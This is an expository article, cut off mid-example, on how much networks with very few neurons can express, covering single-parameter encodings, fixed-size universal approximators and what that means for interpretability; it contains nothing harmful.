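# What neural networks with very few neurons can do, and how far they can be understood

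## Neurons, parameters and what counts as a complex pattern

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the function's numbers, called parameters, until it fits some data. Large language models have billions of parameters, but researchers also study networks with only one, two or a dozen neurons. Some want to know how much such small networks can do, while others want to know whether anyone can fully explain a trained network, and a tiny one is the obvious place to start. Even a tiny network can be hard to explain, because a handful of neurons can, under the right conditions, follow any curve or behave chaotically.

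### The neuron and the network

A neuron takes input numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a bias b, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, its activation function:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training changes the weights and the bias but not σ, which the designer chooses. Without σ, a network of any size would compute only one weighted sum of its inputs, which for a single input is a straight line. Five activation functions matter for very small networks.

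| Activation function | What it returns for an input z | At z = −1.5 | At z = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (rectified linear unit) | z if z is positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Step | 1 if z is positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Sine | sin z | −1.00 | 0.60 |
| Floor | z rounded down to a whole number | −2 | 2 |

ReLU is the usual choice in practice. The step and logistic functions are both sigmoidal, which Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, define as bounded, tending to 0 as the input goes to minus infinity and to 1 as it goes to plus infinity. Between these extremes, a sigmoidal function can rise and fall any number of times, and some of the strangest results about small networks depend on this freedom. Sine and floor are rare in working systems, but theorists use them because, unlike ReLU, sine repeats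 forever and floor rounds a continuous input down to a whole number.

In a feedforward network the numbers travel one way, from the input through one or more hidden layers of neurons to an output that is normally a plain weighted sum. With one input x and one hidden layer of m neurons, the whole network is

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘx + bₘ) + c

Conventions for counting layers differ. Augustine (2024), in *A Survey on Universal Approximation Theorems*, includes the output layer in a network's depth, while Mukherjee and Talukdar count only hidden layers. A network's size in neurons normally means the number of hidden neurons.

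A recurrent network has a loop: its neurons also receive their own earlier outputs. The list of current outputs is the network's state, h, and the same weights produce each new state from the last one. A good small specimen comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. Its recurrent networks read a sequence of numbers one at a time and update the state by

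hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + V xₜ)

where xₜ is the number that arrives at step t, V holds the weights on that number, and W holds the weights from each neuron to itself and to the others. These networks have no biases. After the last number a further set of weights turns the state into an answer.

### Neurons, parameters, bits

People call a network small when it has few neurons, when it has few parameters (weights and biases together), or when it takes little memory to store. A network can be very small by one of these measures and large by another.

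A feedforward network with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of W neurons has 3W + 1 parameters: an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight for each neuron, plus one output bias. With two neurons, it has 7 parameters. ARC's smallest network for finding the second-largest number in a sequence also has two neurons but has 10 parameters: two input weights, four weights between the neurons and four output weights. With sixteen neurons, the feedforward network would have 49 parameters, while ARC's sixteen-neuron recurrent network has 432. Of those, 256 connect the neurons to one another, because the number of these connections grows with the square of the number of neurons.

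The number of parameters doesn't show how much information each one holds. A typical computer format gives a number 32 bits (binary digits), so ten parameters occupy 320 bits. Mathematics sets no such limit, since a real number can have endless digits. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, packs 50 data points at 8 bits each into one parameter, which then needs 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits. That single parameter holds more than all ten of ARC's do in the 32-bit format. Boué objects that practitioners often use the parameter count to measure what a model can express, and his construction suggests that the count is nearly meaningless without the precision.

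In *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026) therefore track all three quantities. They call the total number of binary digits in a network's parameters its bit complexity.

### Curves, labels and trajectories

"Complex pattern" is as hard to define as "small". The pattern may be a curve, the graph of the function the network computes. The network is then judged by how closely it can match a given target curve. The strict version of this test uses the largest error anywhere on the interval, because a good average can hide a large error at one point.

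A pattern may also be a labelling of points, in which the network marks each point 0 or 1, usually according to whether its output is above zero. The standard measure of a model's ability to produce such labellings is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced it around 1970. It is the largest number of points that, in at least one arrangement, the model can label in every possible way by changing its parameters. If there is no largest number, the VC dimension is infinite.

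Three classifiers on the number line, each with exactly one parameter, give a feel for it:

- A threshold rule labels a number 1 if it exceeds t. It can give one point either label, but with two points it can never mark the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. Its VC dimension is 1.
- An interval of fixed length that slides along the line can pick out either, both or neither of two nearby points. Of three points it cannot take the outer two and skip the middle one, so its VC dimension is 2.
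- A rule that labels x by the sign of sin(θx) has infinite VC dimension.

So one parameter can mean almost no flexibility or an unlimited amount, even before anyone builds a network.

For a recurrent network, the natural pattern is a trajectory, the sequence of states over time. For example, a single ReLU neuron with a bias of 1 that receives its own last output with weight −1 alternates forever between 0 and 1 if it starts at 0, and between 0.3 and 0.7 if it starts at 0.3. Other trajectories settle at a point, and some are chaotic, meaning that they stay bounded but tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The update rule can be one short line in all these cases, so its length is a poor predictor of the trajectory.

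### The classical theorem needs more and more neurons

The best-known result about what networks can express is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko published a version in 1989, showing that for any continuous sigmoidal activation function, any continuous function f on the unit cube (where every input is between 0 and 1) and any tolerance ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of f at every point of the cube.

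Ken-ichi Funahashi independently proved much the same thing in the same year for sigmoidal functions that are continuous and never decrease, and so did Kurt Hornik and colleagues. In 1991 Hornik extended the result to every activation function that is continuous, bounded and not constant. Moshe Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that every continuous activation function works except polynomials. Polynomials fail because adding neurons cannot raise the degree of the sum. If σ(z) = z², for example, a sum of a thousand neurons is still a quadratic.

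Wang (2025), in *A note on Cybenko's Universal Approximation Theorem*, points out a mistake in Cybenko's proof that may be hard to repair using his original approach. The theorem still holds. Hornik's 1991 result covers every case that Cybenko claimed, since a continuous sigmoidal function is bounded and not constant.

The theorem guarantees that a good enough network exists but sets no limit on its size, which matters when studying very small networks. Mukherjee and Talukdar prove a simple case that shows how the number of neurons grows with the required accuracy. Suppose a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 never rises or falls faster than C per unit of x. Divide the interval into m equal parts and place one step neuron at the left end of each. The neuron at 0 sets the starting height, and each later one switches on at its own position and shifts the output by the curve's change since the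 previous position. The resulting staircase is never off by more than C/m, so a tolerance of ε takes C/ε neurons, rounded up. With C = 1, that is 100 neurons for an error of 0.01 and 1,000 for an error of 0.001.

This kind of construction needs far more neurons as the number of inputs grows, because covering a d-dimensional cube with cells of side δ takes on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ neurons. Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that this growth can be avoided for a certain class of functions, which m neurons can approximate with an average (root-mean-square) error of at most a constant divided by √m. Reducing that error bound tenfold still takes a hundred times as many neurons.

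Cheng and colleagues note that the neuron count in all the classical statements grows without bound as the error shrinks to zero. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, adds that the theorems do not establish whether gradient descent, the standard training method, would find the right parameters. Universal approximation gives no reason to expect anything of a network with two neurons, although people often cite it as a reason to expect great things of neural networks in general.

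### What two ReLU neurons can draw

Augustine's survey contains a convenient example with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(2x − 4) + ReLU(−x − 3)

The first neuron is zero until x = 2 and then rises with slope 2. The second is zero to the right of x = −3 and rises with slope 1 as x moves further left. Their sum falls to zero at x = −3, stays flat until x = 2 and then rises, so it has two bends and three straight pieces. No choice of parameters gives more pieces. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) states in a lemma that a ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer with weight w and bias b bends the output only at x = −b/w, so two neurons produce at most two bends and three pieces.

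*Neural Network Approximation* (2020) notes that one layer of W ReLU neurons cannot produce every curve with W + 1 pieces. For two neurons, this can be checked case by case, since each neuron is active on only one side of its fold. If both are active to the right, the left-hand piece is flat. If both are active to the left, the right-hand piece is flat. If they face away from each other, as in Augustine's example, the middle piece is flat. If they face each other, both are active in the middle, where the slope is the sum of the outer two. A curve with slopes 1, 3 and 1 fits none of these cases, so two neurons cannot draw it. They cannot draw an N shape either, because it has no flat piece and two rising slopes cannot add up to a falling one.

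The same reasoning gives the VC dimension. A network whose graph cannot form an N, upright or reversed, can cross zero at most twice, so its labels change at most twice along the line. It can label three points in every possible way but cannot label four points 1, 0, 1, 0, so its VC dimension is 3.

The network does all this with seven parameters, but they are not all independent. Doubling a neuron's incoming weight and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the curve unchanged. Apart from the direction each neuron faces, the network has only five independent quantities: the position and strength of each fold, and the overall height.

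### Ways past the limit, and the hope about small models

The three-piece limit depends on ordinary ReLU neurons that handle the input once. Change any part of that and it goes.

One way to get a complex pattern from very few neurons is to put far more digits into a parameter than any normal format allows, as Boué does, and supply a formula that can read them out. Another is to change the activation function. *Deep Network Approximation* (2021) gives a computable one with which a network of fixed size can approximate any continuous function on a cube to any accuracy by changing only its parameters. The remaining way is to reuse the same few neurons, or copies of them, which a recurrent network does over time and a feedforward network does through depth. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows that the number of linear pieces in a feedforward network can grow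 exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. For example, ten layers of two ReLU neurons can produce a sawtooth with 512 teeth, or 1,024 straight pieces, while the same twenty neurons in a single layer can produce at most 21 pieces.

None of these changes makes the network look much bigger on paper, so a model small enough to print on a page may still be hard to understand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines a strict standard for understanding a model, called simulatability. In this sense, a model is transparent if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton used the idea to challenge the common view that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. He argued that a compact neural network could be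 more transparent than a linear model with a great many inputs or a very deep decision tree.

Two ReLU neurons used once can be understood by hand, because seven numbers determine the shape of any curve they can produce. But a parameter that stores 1,000 data points at 8 bits each has about 2,400 decimal digits, which also fit on a page. Someone could decode it by hand and learn only the data.

For ARC, explaining a trained model means working out from its weights how well it performs, without simply running it on examples and counting the mistakes. Being able to follow the model's steps is not enough. The models in *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32. The next largest on which ARC spent substantial effort has sixteen neurons and 432 parameters, and its attempt to understand that model fell short.

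## One adjustable number that fits any data set

The rule that labels a number x by the sign of sin(wx) has a single parameter, w, and infinite VC dimension. As a network, it is one sine neuron with one weight and no bias, followed by a check of whether the output is above zero. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) credits E. Levin and J.S. Denker with the proof that the VC dimension is infinite, which shows how to choose w.

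### Labels in the digits of a weight

Put the first point at 0.1, the second at 0.01, the third at 0.001 and so on. Let bᵢ be 1 if point i should get a minus and 0 if it should get a plus. The weight is then

w = π(1 + 10b₁ + 100b₂ + 1,000b₃ + …)

For the labels minus, plus, minus, this gives w = π(1 + 10 + 1,000) = 1,011π. The sine of a number is positive between 0 and π, negative between π and 2π, and repeats from there. Its sign is therefore plus when the number divided by π, rounded down, is even, and minus when it is odd.

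| Point x | wx | Whole multiples of π | sin(wx) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101.1π | 101 (odd) | −0.31 | minus |
| 0.01 | 10.11π | 10 (even) | 0.34 | plus |
| 0.001 | 1.011π | 1 (odd) | −0.03 | minus |

The digits of 1011 are, from right to left, a final 1 and then the labels b₁, b₂ and b₃. Multiplying by 0.1 puts b₁ just before the decimal point, multiplying by 0.01 puts b₂ there, and so on. The digits further left stand for tens, hundreds and thousands, which are all even, so bᵢ alone determines whether the whole number before the point is odd or even. The final 1 ensures a nonzero digit after the point, which is needed because the sine of an exact multiple of π is zero and has no sign.

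Czech Technical University's *Statistical Machine Learning (WS2025/26) Seminar* (2025) gives the same argument for m points. The argument works for every m and every choice of labels, so the VC dimension is infinite.

Teachers at the University of Washington (2026) set this proof as an exercise to show an exception to a common pattern, in which the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. An upright rectangle in the plane, for example, has four parameters and VC dimension 4. They add that a class of rules with few parameters may not be learnable, meaning that no finite number of examples guarantees good performance on new ones.

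The recipe depends on where the points are. Burges shows that the sine rule cannot label the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 plus, plus, minus, plus. Only the remainder δ of w after whole turns of 2π matters. The first two pluses require δ to lie between 0 and π/2, and the minus at 3 requires it to be above π/3. But then 4δ lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the last point gets a minus. The rule still has infinite VC dimension, because that requires only that, for each size, some set of points can be labelled in every possible way.

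Making sin(ωx) match particular values is harder than making it match signs. Harman, Kulkarni and Narayanan prove that sin(ωx) can come arbitrarily close to any values between −1 and 1 at a given set of points exactly when those points are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with integer multipliers adds up to zero unless every multiplier is zero. The item numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in a list of data are not independent, because 2 is twice 1. If sin(ω) is 0, then sin(2ω) is also 0, so the sine cannot return 0 for item 1 and 1 for item 2. Fitting any list requires a formula in which the value for one item doesn't restrict the value for the next.

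### How Boué packs samples into one number

Boué's formula is

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a sample in the list (0, 1, 2, …) and α is the adjustable parameter. The constant τ is a whole number, fixed in advance, that sets how many binary digits each sample gets. Any data set works once it is written as a list of numbers and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The idea is easier to see without the sine. Doubling a binary fraction moves all its digits one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does to a decimal. If you then drop the digit in front of the point, the next digit becomes the first one after it. So a long binary fraction can hold a whole list, and repeating these two steps brings its entries to the front in turn.

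Take the samples 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, which in four binary digits each are 1100, 0100 and 1000. Joined together, the digits make the binary number 0.110001001000, which is 0.767578125 in decimal. This is close to the first sample. Doubling it four times multiplies it by 16 and gives 12.28125. Dropping the 12 leaves 0.28125, which is close to the second sample. Four more doublings give 4.5, and dropping the 4 leaves exactly 0.5, the third sample. Each value is off by less than 1/16, because the only error comes from the later samples' digits, which follow the sample's own four.

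Boué calls this version "scaffolding" and objects that dropping the whole part makes the function jump. To get a smooth formula he uses the logistic map (not to be confused with the logistic activation function), a standard example of chaos:

z → 4z(1 − z)

If z is sin²θ, then 1 − z is cos²θ, and 4 sin²θ cos²θ equals sin²(2θ). One step of the map therefore doubles the angle. For example, z = 0.25 has an angle of 30°, and the map sends it to 0.75, which is sin² 60°. After k steps from a starting value z₀, the result is

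zₖ = sin²(2ᵏ · arcsin √z₀)

Most chaotic systems have no such closed form. This one does because a change of variable turns it into repeated doubling of a binary number, and the sine repeats every whole turn, so the whole-number part doesn't have to be dropped after each doubling. Boué's formula gives the value at every τ-th step, with α as the starting value.

To build α, convert each sample y to the angle arcsin √y, express the angle as a fraction of a full turn and keep the first τ binary digits. Then string the digits together into one number A and set α = sin²(2πA). With τ = 8, the same three samples give:

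| Sample | Angle as a fraction of a turn | First eight binary digits | What the formula returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.1667 | 00101010 | 0.737 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 00010101 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 00100000 | 0.500 |

The 24 digits give A = 0.16438484… and α = 0.7374826…. The later samples depend on the later digits of α. Rounding α to 0.7375 leaves the first two outputs almost unchanged but changes the third from 0.50 to 0.76.

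Boué proves that no output is off by more than π/2^(τ−1), which is about 0.025 for τ = 8. This error bound is 2π times larger than the one for plain doubling. Raising τ by one halves the bound and makes A longer by one binary digit per sample. Because the angle never exceeds a quarter turn, each block in the table begins with two zeros, so two of every eight digits store almost no information. Boué, who counts only one of the two zeros, kept this redundancy because removing it would complicate the formula.

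Boué used the formula to reproduce animal shapes drawn as scatter plots, a recording of a man saying "Hello world", and small colour images in the style of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers arranged in a 32-by-32 grid with three colour values per cell. Some values of α have tens of thousands of digits. *spfit*, a separate implementation in the programming language R, stores a record of rising carbon dioxide in one α of nearly 1,700 digits.

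### What follows for counting parameters

Boué built on an earlier result by Steven Piantadosi, then at the University of Rochester. In the abstract of *One parameter is always enough* (2018), Piantadosi states that for any fixed tolerance, there is a formula with one parameter θ, between 0 and 1, that can fit every scatter plot whose x values are whole numbers and whose y values lie between 0 and 1. The formula stays the same for all data sets, and for each finite set of points, some value of θ brings it within the tolerance of every point. This construction also relies on the exact solution of the logistic map.

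Piantadosi's demonstration drew an elephant, as Mother Jones reported in *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018). The elephant alludes to a boast physicists attribute to John von Neumann, that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five.

Piantadosi concludes that counting parameters fails as a measure of complexity once the class of models is "only slightly broad". He also gives a warning, which Mother Jones quotes, to people who use machine learning to discover equations from data. Some simple formulas fit any data set, so a program that searches for a short equation with a good fit could choose one of them and report it as a discovery.

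Boué traces the habit of counting parameters to AIC and BIC, two statistical scores that penalise a model for every parameter it has. Such scores penalise α and the slope of a straight line through the origin equally. Boué prefers measures based on data compression, such as minimum description length, which favours the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes a model's complexity as roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable distributions it contains. Boué's function isn't a probability model, but the idea loosely applies. With 95 samples of eight binary digits each, α can specify at most 2⁷⁶⁰ different data sets, the same number that 95 separate eight-bit parameters could.

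The economist Alex Tabarrok went further, writing that the result proves Occam's razor wrong because even a model with one parameter can overfit. A commenter in the forum discussion of Piantadosi's paper replied that careful versions of the razor have always counted bits, not parameters. The reply seems right, because fitting 1,000 patternless bits of data takes a parameter at least 1,000 bits long, which makes the model no simpler than the data.

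The number of digits in α is informative when the data have a pattern. The logistic map leaves 0.75 unchanged, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, so with α = 0.75 the formula returns 0.75 at every position. Two decimal digits therefore describe a constant series of any length. This series and the "Hello world" recording each need one parameter, but the recording needs far more digits.

### A perfect fit that predicts nothing

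Boué used daily values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, to test what his function does beyond its data. He encoded 95 days in an α of about 230 decimal digits. The function follows the index closely for those 95 days and then returns random values within the range it has already covered. Writing α in decimals means rounding it, which leaves arbitrary binary digits after the last sample. With an exact α, the function in the three-sample example would return 0 for the fourth sample and every later one, because A has no digits left.

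The function is no better between the samples. It is continuous and differentiable, as Boué points out, but with τ = 8 the angle grows 256-fold from each sample to the next. In the example, the output swings up and down more than 21,000 times between the second sample and the third. Halfway between them, the function returns 0.82, whereas a sensible curve would pass between 0.25 and 0.5.

A model that stores all its training data can still predict well on new data. Burges's example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which keeps all its training examples and gives each new point the label of the closest one. Its VC dimension is infinite, and it makes no errors on the training set provided no two examples with different labels coincide. He contrasts it with a model he calls a notebook classifier, which has room to write down the labels of m training examples and gives every other example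 the same label. If half of all examples are positive, it is right about everything in the notebook and right half the time about the rest. Its VC dimension is only m. So knowing whether a model's VC dimension is finite isn't enough to tell whether it will predict well. The nearest-neighbour rule works when similar inputs tend to have similar answers. Boué's function is closer to the notebook classifier, because it has no rule that connects a new input to the stored ones.

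The function also doesn't learn in the usual sense. Boué puts "learned" in quotation marks because the encoding recipe gives α directly, without trial and error. Ordinary training would have a hard time finding α. As α goes from 0 to 1, the output for the third sample in the example rises and falls 32,768 times, and this count grows 256-fold with each further sample. Gradient descent makes small changes that reduce the error, and here nearly every such change leads into one of a huge number of dips where the error is still too high.

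### The decoder and the stored content

The formula completely describes how the model produces each output. The model finds the angle that belongs to α, doubles it xτ times, then takes the sine and squares it. With three samples, the model passes Lipton's test of simulatability, since a person with a calculator can work through every step in a few minutes.

But α looks random when written in decimal. The value that stores the carbon dioxide record begins 0.04168427, and nothing in those digits suggests carbon dioxide. Without the formula, a reader might never find out that the number stores anything. If the reader converted α back to its angle and wrote the angle in binary, though, almost every block of digits would start with two zeros.

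One can understand the decoder without understanding the stored content. The formula is the same for the elephant, the share prices and the voice, so knowing it isn't enough to identify which of them a given α holds. One has to decode α, and the result is only a list of numbers. To hear "Hello world", one has to play the list as sound at about 11,000 values per second, and to see an image, one has to fold the list into a grid. Neither the formula nor α contains these instructions. The decoder can be fully described in one line, but a full description of the content is about as long as the data, unless the data have a pattern that allows a shorter one.

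A trained network has a similar division between its update rule and its weights. The rule of ARC's recurrent networks is also one line long and known from the start, but researchers still have to explain what the weights make it do. We know what α contains because Boué put the samples there himself. Nobody writes a trained network's weights by hand, so they might hold memorised cases, a general rule or a mixture. Large networks can fit even randomly labelled data, and Boué asks how much of a well-trained one's weights comes from brute-force memorisation and how much from meaningful learning.

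## Networks of fixed size that approximate every continuous function

Boué's formula matches a list of samples but swings wildly between them. Approximating a continuous curve is harder because the error has to stay small at every point of an interval. A network with one hidden neuron can still do this for every continuous curve and every tolerance, if its designer can choose the activation function freely. Guliyev and Ismailov (2016), in *A single hidden layer feedforward network with only one neuron*, construct a suitable activation function and provide a program that computes it.

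### A catalogue of curves inside the activation function

The construction starts from polynomials with rational coefficients, which can come as close as desired to any continuous curve on a closed interval. There are infinitely many of them, but it is possible to number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. Guliyev and Ismailov do this and then draw the whole list into the graph of the activation function, one polynomial after another. In the version they plot, polynomial number m occupies the stretch from 2m − 1 to 2m, and smooth joins fill the gaps. Their numbering rule gives the following first entries:

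| Entry | Stretch of the activation function | Polynomial on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 to 6 | −x |
| 4 | 7 to 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 to 10 | x |
| 6 | 11 to 12 | −1 − x |
| 7 | 13 to 14 | −x² |

The neuron's bias selects the entry. If x runs from 0 to 1 and the input weight is 1, a bias of 9 gives the activation function σ inputs from 9 to 10, where its graph has the shape of the line x. A bias of 13 would select −x².

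The polynomials cannot appear at full size, because a sigmoidal function has to tend to 1 on the far right. Guliyev and Ismailov therefore shrink each one and lift it into a thin band just below 1. The output weight and output bias undo this. For entry 5, σ rises from 0.9019 to 0.9510, and

20.387 · σ(x + 9) − 18.387 = x

up to rounding. For an interval of another length, the input weight rescales x. The length of the interval fixes that weight, so only three numbers depend on the target curve: the bias, the output weight and the output bias.

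The activation function is infinitely differentiable. It increases until the catalogue begins, and from there stays within λ of an increasing function. The designer can make λ as small as desired, so the ripples that encode every polynomial can be too shallow to notice on a plot.

If the activation function doesn't have to be sigmoidal, the polynomials don't need to be shrunk. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, writes them into the activation function at full size. The output weight can then always be 1 and the output bias 0, so only the neuron's bias depends on the target. Like Boué's α, this one number specifies everything, but Ismailov's network also follows the curve between the samples.

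### Finding the entry

The theorem guarantees that a suitable entry exists for every continuous curve, but finding its number can be infeasible. Guliyev and Ismailov give a procedure for curves of limited steepness. It builds a polynomial from the curve's values at evenly spaced points, rounds the coefficients to fractions and works out where the result stands in the list. For a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, their formula calls for a polynomial of degree 476 for a tolerance of 0.1 and degree 47,515 for a tolerance of 0.01.

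The numbering causes more trouble than the degree. The line x is entry 5, but the line x/100 is entry 2^(2^100) + 1, a number with more than 10³⁰ binary digits. Guliyev and Ismailov warn that for some functions a computer cannot produce the entry number. Their 2016 paper contains no worked example of an approximation.

The list doesn't need separate entries for x and x/100, because the output weight can multiply by 1/100. A year later, Guliyev and Ismailov (2017), in *On the approximation by single hidden layer feedforward neural networks*, kept only polynomials whose leading coefficient is 1. The new list begins 1, x², x, x² − x, x² − 1, x³. They also made each stretch as long as the target's interval, so every input weight can be 1.

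The second of this network's two neurons only supplies a constant, which is needed because the 2017 formula has no output bias. The first entry in the new list is the constant 1, so the activation function is flat on the stretch for that entry, and a neuron whose bias shifts its input into that stretch returns the same number for every x. With an output bias, which most networks have, one neuron would be enough.

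The shorter list made numerical examples possible. For the cubic x³ + x² − 5x + 3 on the interval from −1 to 1, Guliyev and Ismailov report an exact match, with biases of 467 and 3 and output weights of about 2,059.37 and −2,120.97. They compare this with an earlier method by Hahm and Hong, which uses step neurons and has a maximum error on the same cubic of 0.67 with 8 neurons, 0.17 with 32 and 0.04 with 128.

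Curves that are not polynomials have no exact entry. Guliyev and Ismailov tried two such curves on the same interval, and the bias that selects the entry grew as follows:

| Error bound | Bias for 4x/(4 + x²) | Bias for sin x − x cos(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 283 | 3.6 × 10⁵³ |
| 0.60 | 283 | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| 0.35 | 6.2 × 10¹¹ | 9.5 × 10¹²⁶⁴ |
| 0.10 | 4.7 × 10³⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸⁰²⁸¹ |
| 0.04 | 6.8 × 10⁸² | 5.8 × 10⁶¹⁹⁶³ |
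| 0.01 | 2.9 × 10⁴⁸⁸⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁵⁵⁵⁶¹¹⁵ |

Both curves are smooth and have no fine detail, yet for an error of 0.01 the bias in the last column has more than five million digits. The bias also doesn't grow steadily as the error shrinks, since it is far smaller for an error of 0.04 than for 0.10. Its size depends on where the numbering happens to put the coefficients, so it is a poor guide to how complicated the curve is.

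### Why one hidden layer fails with two or more inputs

A neuron in the first hidden layer receives only one weighted sum of the inputs. With two inputs, this sum stays the same along every line perpendicular to the neuron's weight vector, and so does the neuron's output. The graph of the output is like a corrugated sheet, which can have any profile in one direction but is constant in the other. Mathematicians call such a function a ridge function. A network with one hidden layer adds up a fixed number of ridge functions.

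Suppose there are two neurons, one depending only on x and the other only on y. Whatever their profiles, the output F satisfies

F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(1,0) + F(0,1)

because both sides contain the same four terms. For the product xy, the left side should be 1 and the right side 0, so the network is off by at least 1/4 at one of the corners. A better choice of weights gets round this particular example, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which is a sum of two ridge functions. A general proof therefore needs a target that defeats every choice of directions.

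Cheng and colleagues take the exponential of x₁² + … + x_d² as the target, where d is the number of inputs. Each neuron's output is constant in some direction, so taking the derivative in that direction removes the neuron. With m neurons, m such derivatives remove the whole network, including its output bias. The same derivatives turn the target into itself times a nonzero polynomial of degree m, so the network cannot equal the target. Because the possible directions form a closed and bounded set, the error is also at least some fixed positive amount, whichever directions are chosen.

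For continuous activation functions, the result goes back to Vladimir Lin and Allan Pinkus in 1993. Guliyev and Ismailov derive a stronger version from it, in which even an unlimited number of neurons fails if their weights point in at most a fixed number k of directions.

Ismailov complains that hundreds of papers describe greater accuracy as necessarily requiring more neurons. This is true of networks with one hidden layer and two or more inputs, but not of those with only one input, as the catalogue shows. It is also false for networks with two hidden layers. *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks* (2018) explains that, for these networks, a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov rules out any general limit on what a fixed number of neurons can approximate.

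### Kolmogorov's theorem and the first fixed-size networks

Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, from 1957, concerns continuous functions of d variables on the unit cube, with d at least 2. Each of them is exactly equal to a sum of the form

f(x₁, …, x_d) = Φ₁(φ₁,₁(x₁) + … + φ₁,d(x_d)) + … + Φ₂d₊₁(φ₂d₊₁,₁(x₁) + … + φ₂d₊₁,d(x_d))

All the functions on the right are continuous and take a single input. The inner functions φ are the same for every f, and only the outer functions Φ depend on f. If f has two variables, there are ten inner and five outer functions.

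The formula reduces a problem with many inputs to several problems with one input, which a neuron with a built-in catalogue can solve. Ismailov carries this out with a later version of the theorem, in which all the outer functions are the same function g and the inner functions have positive weights that add up to 1. Neurons in the first hidden layer approximate the inner functions, and 2d + 1 neurons in the second approximate g. The errors of the first layer do not accumulate because the weights add up to 1, and since the second layer's function is continuous, a small enough error in its input causes only a small error in its output.

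Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus were the first to prove, in 1999, that two hidden layers of fixed size are enough. Their activation function is sigmoidal, always increasing and analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. They proved that this function exists but gave no practical way to compute it. Ismailov, and later Guliyev and Ismailov together, reduced the number of neurons by using a function that is smooth and almost increasing instead of analytic and increasing.

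Maiorov and Pinkus count 9d + 3 hidden neurons, and the later papers count 3d + 2. Cheng and colleagues object that these numbers rest on a nonstandard definition. The network is a sum of subnetworks, each with one second-layer neuron and its own first layer, but the count includes only one first layer.

Ismailov's formula for the 3d + 2 network confirms this. The second layer has 2d + 2 neurons, and each receives the outputs of a group of d first-layer neurons, whose biases may differ between groups. A full count can therefore reach (2d + 2)(d + 1) neurons, which is 18 instead of 8 for two inputs and 242 instead of 32 for ten. The theorems still hold, because the larger number is also the same for every target and every tolerance.

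### Storing a surface as the digits of an integer

Cheng and colleagues divide the unit cube into a grid, store one height for each cell and join all the heights into a single integer, without using Kolmogorov's functions. This resembles Boué's packing, except that the network first rounds the input to a cell. Every point in a cell then gets the same height, so the output is a step function.

Take one input and a grid with spacing 1/3. Rounding 3x down gives the cell number, which is 0, 1 or 2, or 3 at the endpoint x = 1. Suppose the target's heights at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 are 3, 5, 6 and 2, measured in small steps from some lowest level. Written as digits in base 8, with the first height in the lowest place, they give

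3 + 5 × 8 + 6 × 64 + 2 × 512 = 1451

For x = 0.8, rounding 2.4 down gives cell 2, which holds the third height. To recover it, divide by 64 and round down, which removes the two lower digits, and then subtract whatever comes from the higher digits:

⌊1451/64⌋ − 8 × ⌊1451/512⌋ = 22 − 16 = 6

The half-brackets mean rounding down.

With more inputs, the network rounds each coordinate separately and combines the results, again as digits, into one cell number. On a two-dimensional grid with the same spacing, cell numbers run from 0 to 15, and the point (0.8, 0.4) gives 2 and 1, so its cell number is 2 + 4 × 1 = 6.

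The error arises because the target varies within a cell and the stored height is rounded. Cheng and colleagues choose the grid and the height step so that each of these contributes at most half the tolerance. Greater accuracy requires more cells and hence a longer integer, but no additional neurons.

### The arithmetic with d + 3 neurons

To carry out this calculation, a network has to round down and also compute a power of the base that depends on the cell number. Cheng and colleagues combine the two operations in one activation function, which returns 2ᵗ − 1 for a negative input t and rounds t down otherwise. For x = 0.8, the example runs as follows:

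1. The first hidden layer has one neuron per input. Here its only neuron receives 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and returns 2.
2. A single neuron in the second hidden layer receives −1 − 3 × 2 = −7 and returns 2⁻⁷ − 1. The factor 3 appears because 8 is 2³.
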